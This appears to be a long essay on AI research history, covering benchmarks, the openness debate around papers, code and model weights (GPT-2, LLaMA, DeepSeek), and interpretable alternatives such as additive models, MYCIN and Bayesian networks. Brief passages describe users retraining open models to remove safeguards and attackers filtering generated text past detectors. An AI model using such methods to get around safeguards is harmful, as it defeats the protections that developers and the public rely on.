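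In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to guess which of 12 popular image collections a picture came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, against about 8 percent for random guessing, so each collection had recognisable patterns that a network could exploit. They also found that systems trained on one collection usually did worse on another, and urged researchers to test across collections. Routine testing of this kind would have exposed the pneumonia system's shortcut.

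A year later, Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected that the tests had become disconnected from real problems. Raji and colleagues recount her observation that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She wanted the field to measure practical results, such as money or lives saved. Those measures are closer to what people care about, but they take years to collect and it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the algorithm, so they could hardly have replaced a score available within an hour.

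Ali Rahimi gave the best-known warning in 2017, when he and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could make networks work without knowing why, and he called for simple experiments and theorems to explain them. LeCun replied that rejecting methods that work better because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys only under a street light. He was right that insisting on theory first would have delayed useful systems. But his reply does not address how to control a system in untested conditions, where an explanation would be most useful.

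Breiman and Rahimi both wanted researchers to understand their methods better, but neither proposed ranking systems by how well people understood them. Torralba, Efros and Wagstaff wanted better measures of performance. If researchers had adopted all their proposals, AI systems would probably have had fewer hidden faults, but their inner workings would not necessarily have been easier to understand.

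### What benchmarks got right

Before the contests, researchers had few ways to settle which approach worked. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, disagreed about whether to build intelligence with formal logic, and each could demonstrate success on problems he had chosen himself. A DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson quote describes programme managers judging projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Most of the funding went to a small group of researchers at a few universities. With a shared test, an outsider could prove that its method was better, as BBN did in 1987.

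The rankings have also proved fairly reliable. In 2019 Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that had led on the old test generally led on the new one. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it, retrained well-known network designs on it, and got the same ranking. If years of competition had merely fitted the designs to ImageNet's peculiarities, the order should have changed.

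These results are compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings. Hardt compared different designs that clearly differed in accuracy, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of one design that were almost equally accurate. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which design is more accurate but still poorly predict how a particular trained network will behave under unusual conditions. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the design or the network.

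### Benchmarks for safety and interpretability

If researchers pursue whatever earns a high score, one remedy would be to score safety and interpretability as well. Lotfi and colleagues, who include the textbook author Peter Norvig and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, doubt that this will work as well as it did for accuracy. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging, but people have to decide what counts as an interpretable or safe system, and they have not agreed. Decades of experience suggest that systems with better accuracy scores are more capable, but nobody has established that, say, a model that refuses a larger share of harmful requests is safer. If researchers adopt such a measure too early, they may raise scores quickly without making systems safer or more interpretable.

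Lotfi and colleagues also worry that benchmarks filter out ideas that could prove useful later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolves for one purpose and later serves another. For example, the mathematics behind backpropagation appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. An idea needed for interpretability may likewise exist today without a benchmark score that shows its value. They concede that nobody can identify the ideas that benchmarks have eliminated, and all their examples are ideas that survived. The evidence that AI research has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that the narrowing has done any harm.

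Their remedies would keep benchmarks but give them less influence. A conference could rank papers separately by novelty and by performance and accept the best from each list. It could also choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, so that reviewers' shared preference for easily checked numbers would matter less.

Interpretability benchmarks seem to change what researchers work on. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, improved their use of sparse autoencoders in response to the steering benchmark AxBench. The danger that Lotfi and colleagues describe is also real. Méloux and colleagues' tests on random networks showed that an explanation can be plausible and still reveal nothing, so a benchmark that rewarded only plausibility could favour useless methods.

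Even a sound interpretability benchmark would not change the main incentive if it were only a separate leaderboard. In the example of systems A and B, A would lead one list and B the other, and a company that sells accuracy would still build B. To change that choice, someone has to set λ above zero, for instance a customer or regulator who refuses systems below a minimum standard of readability. Such a standard requires a measure good enough to enforce. Lotfi and colleagues warn that governments are already writing benchmarks into AI regulation, and that a bad measure is much harder to replace once it is law.

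## Open publication of papers, code and models

DARPA's speech contests required competing teams to share their methods, and sharing later became normal across AI research. By the late 2010s, many researchers released their papers, code and sometimes trained models for free. This gave AI capabilities to people whom no developer could supervise. It also let outsiders examine systems they would otherwise have known only from company announcements.

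### What each kind of release gives away

A paper explains a method, and code lets other people run it without working out the details themselves. Anyone with a trained model's weights and a suitable computer can run the model, retrain it or examine its internals.

A release matters most to people who can use it but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. It differs for papers, code and weights, and so does what outsiders can check:

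| Released | Who gains most ability | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Skilled researchers who had not had the idea | Whether the argument makes sense |
| Code | Less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper | Whether the method gives the reported results |
| Weights | People who cannot afford the training | What the finished model does, and how |

People who download a model's weights avoid the cost of training it, which can be large. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on graphics processors, which would have cost about $6 million to rent in early 2024.

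A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, block users, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot recall existing copies. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed models are vulnerable to this too, because some companies let customers retrain them.

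### How openness became normal

In 2001 forty editors of *Machine Learning*, then the field's main journal, resigned together. In their letter, which Michael Jordan (2001) sent out in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they complained that the journal charged institutions $1,050 a year for full access and individuals $120. They backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which anyone could read for free. According to JMLR's own history, it invited the old journal's whole board to join.

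The letter was about access and did not discuss misuse, which is unsurprising given how little AI systems could do in 2001. Three of its signers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, later became prominent in warning about the dangers of AI.

Researchers could then read papers on arXiv, a free server that physicists had used since 1991, months before a journal would have printed them. Companies also released free software for building neural networks, such as Google's TensorFlow in 2015. Users describe the layers and the software computes the gradients by backpropagation, so copying a published design takes far less work.

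By 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly posted their latest work online, though not always with code. Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that one reason companies allow this is that it helps them hire the best people, since publishing builds a researcher's reputation.

OpenAI made openness part of its name. In its founding announcement of December 2015, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, it promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish. Two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, argued that AI would be safer if many people had it, because most of them would have good intentions and could contain the few who did not.

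OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, advised him that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange became public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces it. OpenAI (2024) had already quoted part of it to show that Musk never expected the company to give away its most advanced AI.

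OpenAI's public statements changed in the same direction. An early page about its mission said that OpenAI would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected to need formal procedures for withholding technology for safety reasons. Its 2018 charter said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security, while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. OpenAI also narrowed its promise about patents, pledging in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use them only defensively.

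### Early arguments against openness

Hassabis had sent Musk a link to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. If Dr. Good publishes everything he has learned but delays building the final system, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and build it first, so the most careless developer in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

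The argument assumes that AI could go from weak to superhuman very quickly and that a superhuman AI would be hard to control. Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if progress were slow and control easy. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, which openness would make harder to hide.

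Dr. Amoral in Alexander's story still needs a supercomputer, and training a leading model has since become so expensive that few organisations can do it. Published ideas alone therefore help him less than Alexander feared, but he gains much more from published weights because someone else has already paid for the training.

Bostrom worked out the racing argument in more detail. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers can differ only in their data and computing power, so the race becomes closer. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make its system safe. With a one-year lead, it can do this work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it will finish four months behind a rival that skips the work. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower.

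A closer race also has more competitors, which raises the chance that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with three rivals and 79 percent with 30.

Bostrom was also sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check, because developers who copy the same code may build systems with the same flaw, which could then all fail together. But he thought publishing safety techniques and an organisation's goals would help, and he expected a little more openness to change the speed of progress only modestly. He also saw an advantage in sharing algorithms, which makes it harder for a small group to take all the benefits of advanced AI.

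The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, went further and announced that it would withhold most of its new results unless it had a particular reason to release them (MIRI, 2018). Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how to direct an AI's goals, and they could not tell in advance whether an insight would also help people build more powerful systems.

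MIRI illustrates the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation more reliable but not faster. The people who invented machine learning relied on probability theory, even though an engineer can build an image recogniser without thinking much about it. MIRI could not say whether its own results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

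MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders. In 2020 it announced that the research behind the policy had largely failed, so the episode cannot show whether secrecy would have kept a dangerous discovery from spreading. The policy also kept outsiders from building on the work or pointing out its mistakes.

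### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company published a paper about the method but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in stages over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between stages left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found texts by the three larger versions:

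| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last increase was small, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing the full model.

Others had built similar models long before November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model over five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding back the weights was futile. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of real misuse but acknowledged that it could not know about every case.

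The release also let outsiders examine GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and others studied how to detect its writing. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research explained how the smallest version completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons. Because GPT-2's weights were public, anyone could test those descriptions.

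Openness about GPT-2 seems to have done more good than harm, but the model was too weak to do much damage. Delaying the full release probably gave researchers some useful time, but it did little to stop others from building similar models, because anyone with enough skill and money could follow the paper. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned whether it had deserved so much publicity.

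### When publication helps attackers

Much of the argument over GPT-2 relied on an analogy with computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this analogy misled people. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it does little harm and helps defenders a lot.

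Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits instead. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change.

Automatic detection of fake content is only a partial defense. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

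Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of science, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. They also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway, because if every team reasoned this way, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

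Their analysis concerns deliberate attacks, but an appendix extends it to accidents. Publication may do more good there, because the fault lies in the technology itself and other researchers can help find and repair it. Much interpretability research aims at this kind of fault.

### Weights that escaped

Later staged releases showed how hard it can be to keep control of a model once others have copies. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

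In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download, so Meta could no longer restrict who used them. Hobbyists soon got the smallest version running on laptops. In March a team at Stanford University taught that version to follow instructions, an ability Meta had not supplied, by training it on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

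The use of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of particular people without their consent is well documented. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people retrained open image models for this purpose. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them is not feasible. Platforms can still take down the images and the retrained models, but only one case at a time.

### The case for open weights

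Kapoor and colleagues argue that critics often overstate the danger of open models because they don't compare it with what people could already do. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They call this added risk marginal risk. To estimate it, researchers have to identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then work out what open models change and how easily defenders could respond. They should also state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse, and only one covered all of this.

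"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, rated the marginal risk of open models as considerable for sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. The second rating soon became outdated, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. The OpenAI models behind the attack were closed, but open models tend to reach similar abilities later. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though most did not.

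Marginal risk can also mislead when each new model is compared only with the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk beforehand. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10 percent, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it to about 2.6 times the original level.

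The benefit most relevant to understanding AI is easier to demonstrate. Kapoor and colleagues call weights essential for several kinds of interpretability and safety research. Recent studies of neurons, weights and steering bear them out:

| Study | Open models examined |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Google's Gemma 2 |
| Arora and colleagues | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Tigges and colleagues | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 |
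| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 and others |
| inneratom-ai | 23 models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Granite |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Pythia-70m and OpenAI's small sparse model |

All six relied on open models. They are a small selection and not a survey of the field, but the pattern exists because outsiders can't measure neurons in a model whose weights are secret. Anthropic's researchers could study features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku because their employer owns it, but other people have to take much of that work on trust. inneratom-ai could check Goodfire's neuron counts and correct one of the figures because Goodfire had used an open model.

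Researchers can't answer every question about a model from its weights alone. They need its training data to find out why it is biased, and copies of the model saved during training to see how a neuron's function changes. The non-profit EleutherAI released both for its Pythia models, but few developers do. Open models are also usually weaker than the best closed ones, so findings about open models may not apply to those closed models.

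Outsiders could in principle examine a model without its developer releasing it publicly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral board that would decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering, and a board would protect them from this. This could preserve much of what open release contributes to understanding models while keeping the weights under control. It would suit planned audits better than open-ended research like that done on GPT-2, because nobody in 2019 could have listed everyone who would later discover something useful about the model.

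### Closed laboratories and copied answers

The leading companies now publish less about how they build their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although some of the questions also changed.

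Safety research has partly been an exception to this trend, as OpenAI predicted in its charter. Google published an account of how it accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, without releasing the model. Bostrom had recommended this kind of partial openness, but it lets the company choose which results outsiders hear about.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average. Test scores may understate the gap, since developers can train open models to do well on the tests.

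One possible reason for the small gap is distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, as the Stanford team did with LLaMA. A developer can collect these answers by sending many questions to a rival's model, without access to its weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. DeepSeek's defenders replied that distillation is common and that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without asking. Outsiders can't easily establish how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's models.

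The dispute also affects oversight. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival can learn more from complete reasoning than from answers alone. But outsiders would also need that reasoning to check how the model reached an answer, so hiding it to prevent copying limited outside scrutiny too, whereas DeepSeek let anyone read the reasoning of its R1 model.

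### Would secrecy have slowed development?

OpenAI also kept o1's training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a model with similar abilities. This suggests that one company's secrecy delays its rivals by months, as it did with GPT-2. But DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared, and by announcing o1, OpenAI let every rival know that such training could work.

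These examples are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the whole field had been secretive. DeepSeek's researchers could catch up quickly because they had years of published work to build on, including the transformer, which Google described in 2017. If Google had kept it private, OpenAI could not have built GPT-2 as it did. Other researchers might have found something similar, since translation systems already used attention, and more than one person discovered the mathematics of backpropagation. But each rediscovery would have taken time. I think secrecy across the field from about 2012 would probably have slowed progress by more than a few months, although nobody can say by how much.

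Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain, because researchers wanted to publish, companies competed to hire them, and people who changed jobs took ideas with them. Publishing papers but keeping weights private was much more practical, and several companies did this. Wider adoption would have kept finished models away from people who could not afford to train one, but it would have done little to slow a rich rival. It would also have deprived interpretability researchers outside the companies of nearly everything they work on.

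It is clearer that secrecy has hidden AI development than that it has slowed it. The public learned from a news report, not from OpenAI, that the company's Astra model might use recurrent depth. Pachocki offered reassurance by comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's, but outsiders cannot check the comparison because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

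## The alternatives proposed at the time: rules, probabilistic models and simple statistical models

In the mid-1990s, a Pittsburgh-led research group trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best, but the group decided not to try it on patients because a simpler model had learned an alarming pattern from the same kind of data, and nobody could check what else the network had learned.

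### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells how one of the simpler models, a program that learned if-then rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they thought the pattern was real because hospitals usually put asthmatics straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

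Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 3% | 13% | 11% |

Asthma raises the risk of death under either kind of care, but asthmatics die less often overall because of the treatment they receive. A model trained only on the last column would recommend sending them home without that treatment.

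The group assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics. But hospitals might also treat pregnant women more aggressively, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The group chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but it gives each feature a single weight, so a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

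So the readable models were as wrong about asthma as the network probably was, and readability helped only because doctors already knew enough to recognize the error. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that chest pain and heart disease also looked protective in the same data, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner had found no rules about them, so reading its rules could not reveal these patterns. Caruana adds that an insurer estimating costs could safely use the asthma pattern, because the insurer would be predicting deaths under the usual care.

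### How much accuracy the group gave up

Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, a large gap. On another, the gap was only about 0.02.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from the second dataset and tested them on 4,352 others. They then compared death rates among the patients to whom each model gave the lowest predicted risk. The rates for the different models were within one percentage point of each other, both for the lowest-risk 10 percent of patients and for the lowest-risk 60 percent. The network used 46 findings per patient and about 600 weights,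 while one of the simplest models used nine findings and ten numbers.

A gap of one percentage point could still matter when death rates are only 1 or 2 percent. The test was too small to show whether the models' performance really differed. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would require between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

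The rule learner also shows why the group could not simply pick the model with the highest accuracy. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, print some of its rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". They made different versions by changing how heavily the program penalised calling a patient low-risk who then died:

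| Penalty for a missed death, relative to a false alarm | Accuracy | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 89.9% | 4,305 | 422 |
| 30 times as heavy | 44.6% | 1,521 | 15 |

The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1 percent in the low-risk group, and only the second version achieved it. The first version would have ranked higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it classified almost all patients as low-risk.

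### Additive models

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a kind of model that is both readable and more flexible than logistic regression. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a baseline, f₁ might be the curve for age, and a term such as f₁₂ covers two features that matter in combination. The model converts the total score into a probability of death with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. For an 86-year-old patient with a very high fever and asthma, age adds 0.35, the fever adds 1, and asthma subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.05, a risk of 26 percent. If a doctor objects to the asthma term and sets it to zero, the risk rises to 30 percent and the other terms don't change.

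The pneumonia model had 56 terms. Its graphs immediately showed the asthma pattern and similar ones for chronic lung disease and chest pain. The heart rate graph looked so odd that the researchers checked the data and found that hospitals had recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning normal.

Readability cost no accuracy here. The other dataset in the table concerns patients who return to hospital within 30 days:

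| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana and colleagues did not retrain the old neural network, but it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the additive model. With the additive model, the 1990s group might not have had to choose between accuracy and safety.

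The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study in full, so the researchers explained individual predictions by listing the terms that contributed most. Editing these models also has limits, because a pattern's effect is spread across correlated features. Removing the asthma term, for example, may leave part of the effect in the term for wheezing.

### Expert systems

The Pittsburgh program learned its rules from data, whereas the builders of the first expert systems wrote rules by hand after questioning specialists. Bruce Buchanan, one of Ambrosino's co-authors, had helped develop MYCIN, one of the best known expert systems, at Stanford University in the 1970s. MYCIN used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was that a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism that grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*, with a strength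 of 0.6 out of 1. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN combined the strengths as 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had used.

In a blind test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, partly because doctors had to type in every finding at a terminal.

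Expert systems worked best in narrow fields where specialists could put their knowledge into words. XCON configured computers successfully for years, though maintaining it became a burden. Extending the approach to everyday knowledge was far harder. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form. His staff entered millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never came close to the range of a current language model. Engineers had little to write down for tasks such as recognising a face, because people can't state the rules they use.

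### Bayesian networks and causal models

MYCIN's formula for combining evidence agreed with probability theory only under strong assumptions. Judea Pearl offered a sounder method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a point in a diagram, and arrows lead to it from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The probability of any complete description of a patient is then a product of small pieces:

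P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A full table of probabilities for 46 yes-or-no findings would have about 70 trillion entries. If no finding depends directly on more than three others, 368 numbers are enough, and a specialist can check each of them.

Pearl later extended these diagrams to the effects of actions, which the pneumonia group needed to know. For the invented figures used earlier, the diagram has arrows from asthma to care, from asthma to death and from care to death. Observing that a patient has asthma gives a risk of death of 7.5 percent. If a doctor decides to give ordinary care, that decision replaces the usual influence of asthma on care, so the arrow from asthma to care disappears. The risk is then 30 percent for asthmatics and 13 percent for others.

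The calculation is correct only if the diagram is correct. The diagram assumes that nothing else affects both care and death, which would be false if doctors sent the sickest patients to intensive care. The real data also covered only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that someone with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption the asthma rule had shown to be unsafe. A randomised trial could have tested it, but they judged it unethical to send severely ill patients home at random. A causal model would have made it easier to see that data on patients treated at home were missing, but it could not have supplied those data.

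Bayesian networks succeeded in diagnosing diseases and finding faults in machines. Pathfinder helped pathologists tell apart more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper, who later led the pneumonia evaluation, proved that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with their size. A greater obstacle for vision and language was that someone had to name the variables. A photograph comes as a million brightness values, and a Bayesian network over those values would be no easier to understand than a neural network.

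### Putting rules into networks and getting them out

Some researchers tried to combine readable rules with learning. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed KBANN, a method that turns an expert's rules into a neural network. For the rule "if A and B but not C, then D", KBANN makes a unit for D with weights of 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of −6. When the rule applies, the unit's sum is 2 and its activation, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.88. In every other case the sum is −2 or less, and the activation is at most 0.12. KBANN then trains the network with backpropagation, which adjusts the weights to fit examples.

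An early test used 106 stretches of DNA, half of them promoters, the sites where a cell starts to copy a gene. The experts' rules alone identified none of the promoters. A neural network built from those rules and then trained on examples made 4 errors, compared with 8 for an ordinary neural network and 19 for a program that learned decision trees. The rules were a useful starting point even though they were partly wrong, at least with so few examples.

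Towell and Shavlik also turned trained networks back into rules. If a trained unit has weights of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 and a bias of −6, it turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on, so a person can replace the numbers with "at least two of these three". The method relies on units keeping their original meanings during training. Starting from meaningful rules makes this more likely, but training to reduce the final error doesn't guarantee it, as the toy car's distance estimate showed.

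Mark Craven and Shavlik removed this requirement in 1996. Their program Trepan used a network only to label as many invented inputs as necessary, without examining its inside, and built a decision tree that gave similar answers. This works on almost any model, but the tree only approximates it. Cynthia Rudin objects to such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If a tree agrees with a network 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Even where the answers match, the two may have used different features.

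### Program-like models and Marcus's case for hybrids

By the 2010s, critics of deep learning were also arguing that people learn differently. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues described a model that learned to recognise a handwritten character from one example by working out how someone might have drawn it. It represented the character as a small program of pen strokes and their relations, which a person can inspect. When finding the same character among 20 candidates, the model was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 8.0 percent for the best neural network tested.

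Lake and other colleagues generalised the argument in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They wanted machines to build causal models of the world out of reusable parts, starting from basic ideas about objects and other people's goals. They cited the video game *Frostbite*, in which a neural network trained on about 924 hours of play scored far below people who had practised for two hours. They mainly wanted machines to learn quickly and flexibly, and readability was a side benefit. The character program also depended on its designers' knowledge of handwriting, and nobody has built a comparable program for ordinary text or photographs.

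In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for huge datasets, its opacity and the difficulty of building dependable products with it. He suggested that progress in deep learning might be close to stalling, which turned out to be wrong for language models. He also recommended combining deep learning with symbolic systems, which handle explicit rules and facts, an approach that has since had some success. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic program to derive the proof. A person can check every step of such a proof without knowing why the network made its suggestions. People can therefore make sure the result is correct, but only in fields that have exact rules for checking it.

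### Who chose readable methods for safety

The pneumonia group rejected a neural network explicitly to avoid harming patients, but few advocates of the other methods made safety their main goal. Lake wanted faster learning, and Pearl's early work was about reasoning soundly from uncertain evidence.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated from 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that society should demand transparency, among other properties, of software that takes over human judgements. To illustrate the risk, they described a bank whose program approves fewer loans for black applicants although it never sees anyone's race. If the program is a complicated neural network, they wrote, finding out why may be almost impossible. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses,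 which can reveal race.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in a 2013 essay, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, that testing a system from the outside can give some confidence in it, but engineers can check it in more ways if they can also inspect how it works. He described a common view that logic-based methods are usually more transparent than statistical ones, and that many of AI's most useful methods are among the least transparent. He treated this as a rough rule with exceptions and left open how it would apply to much more capable systems.

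Both works identified the problem before deep learning became dominant, but neither offered a readable method that could compete at recognising speech or images. In 2013, a laboratory that used the methods they favoured would have had to give up those tasks or do them much worse.

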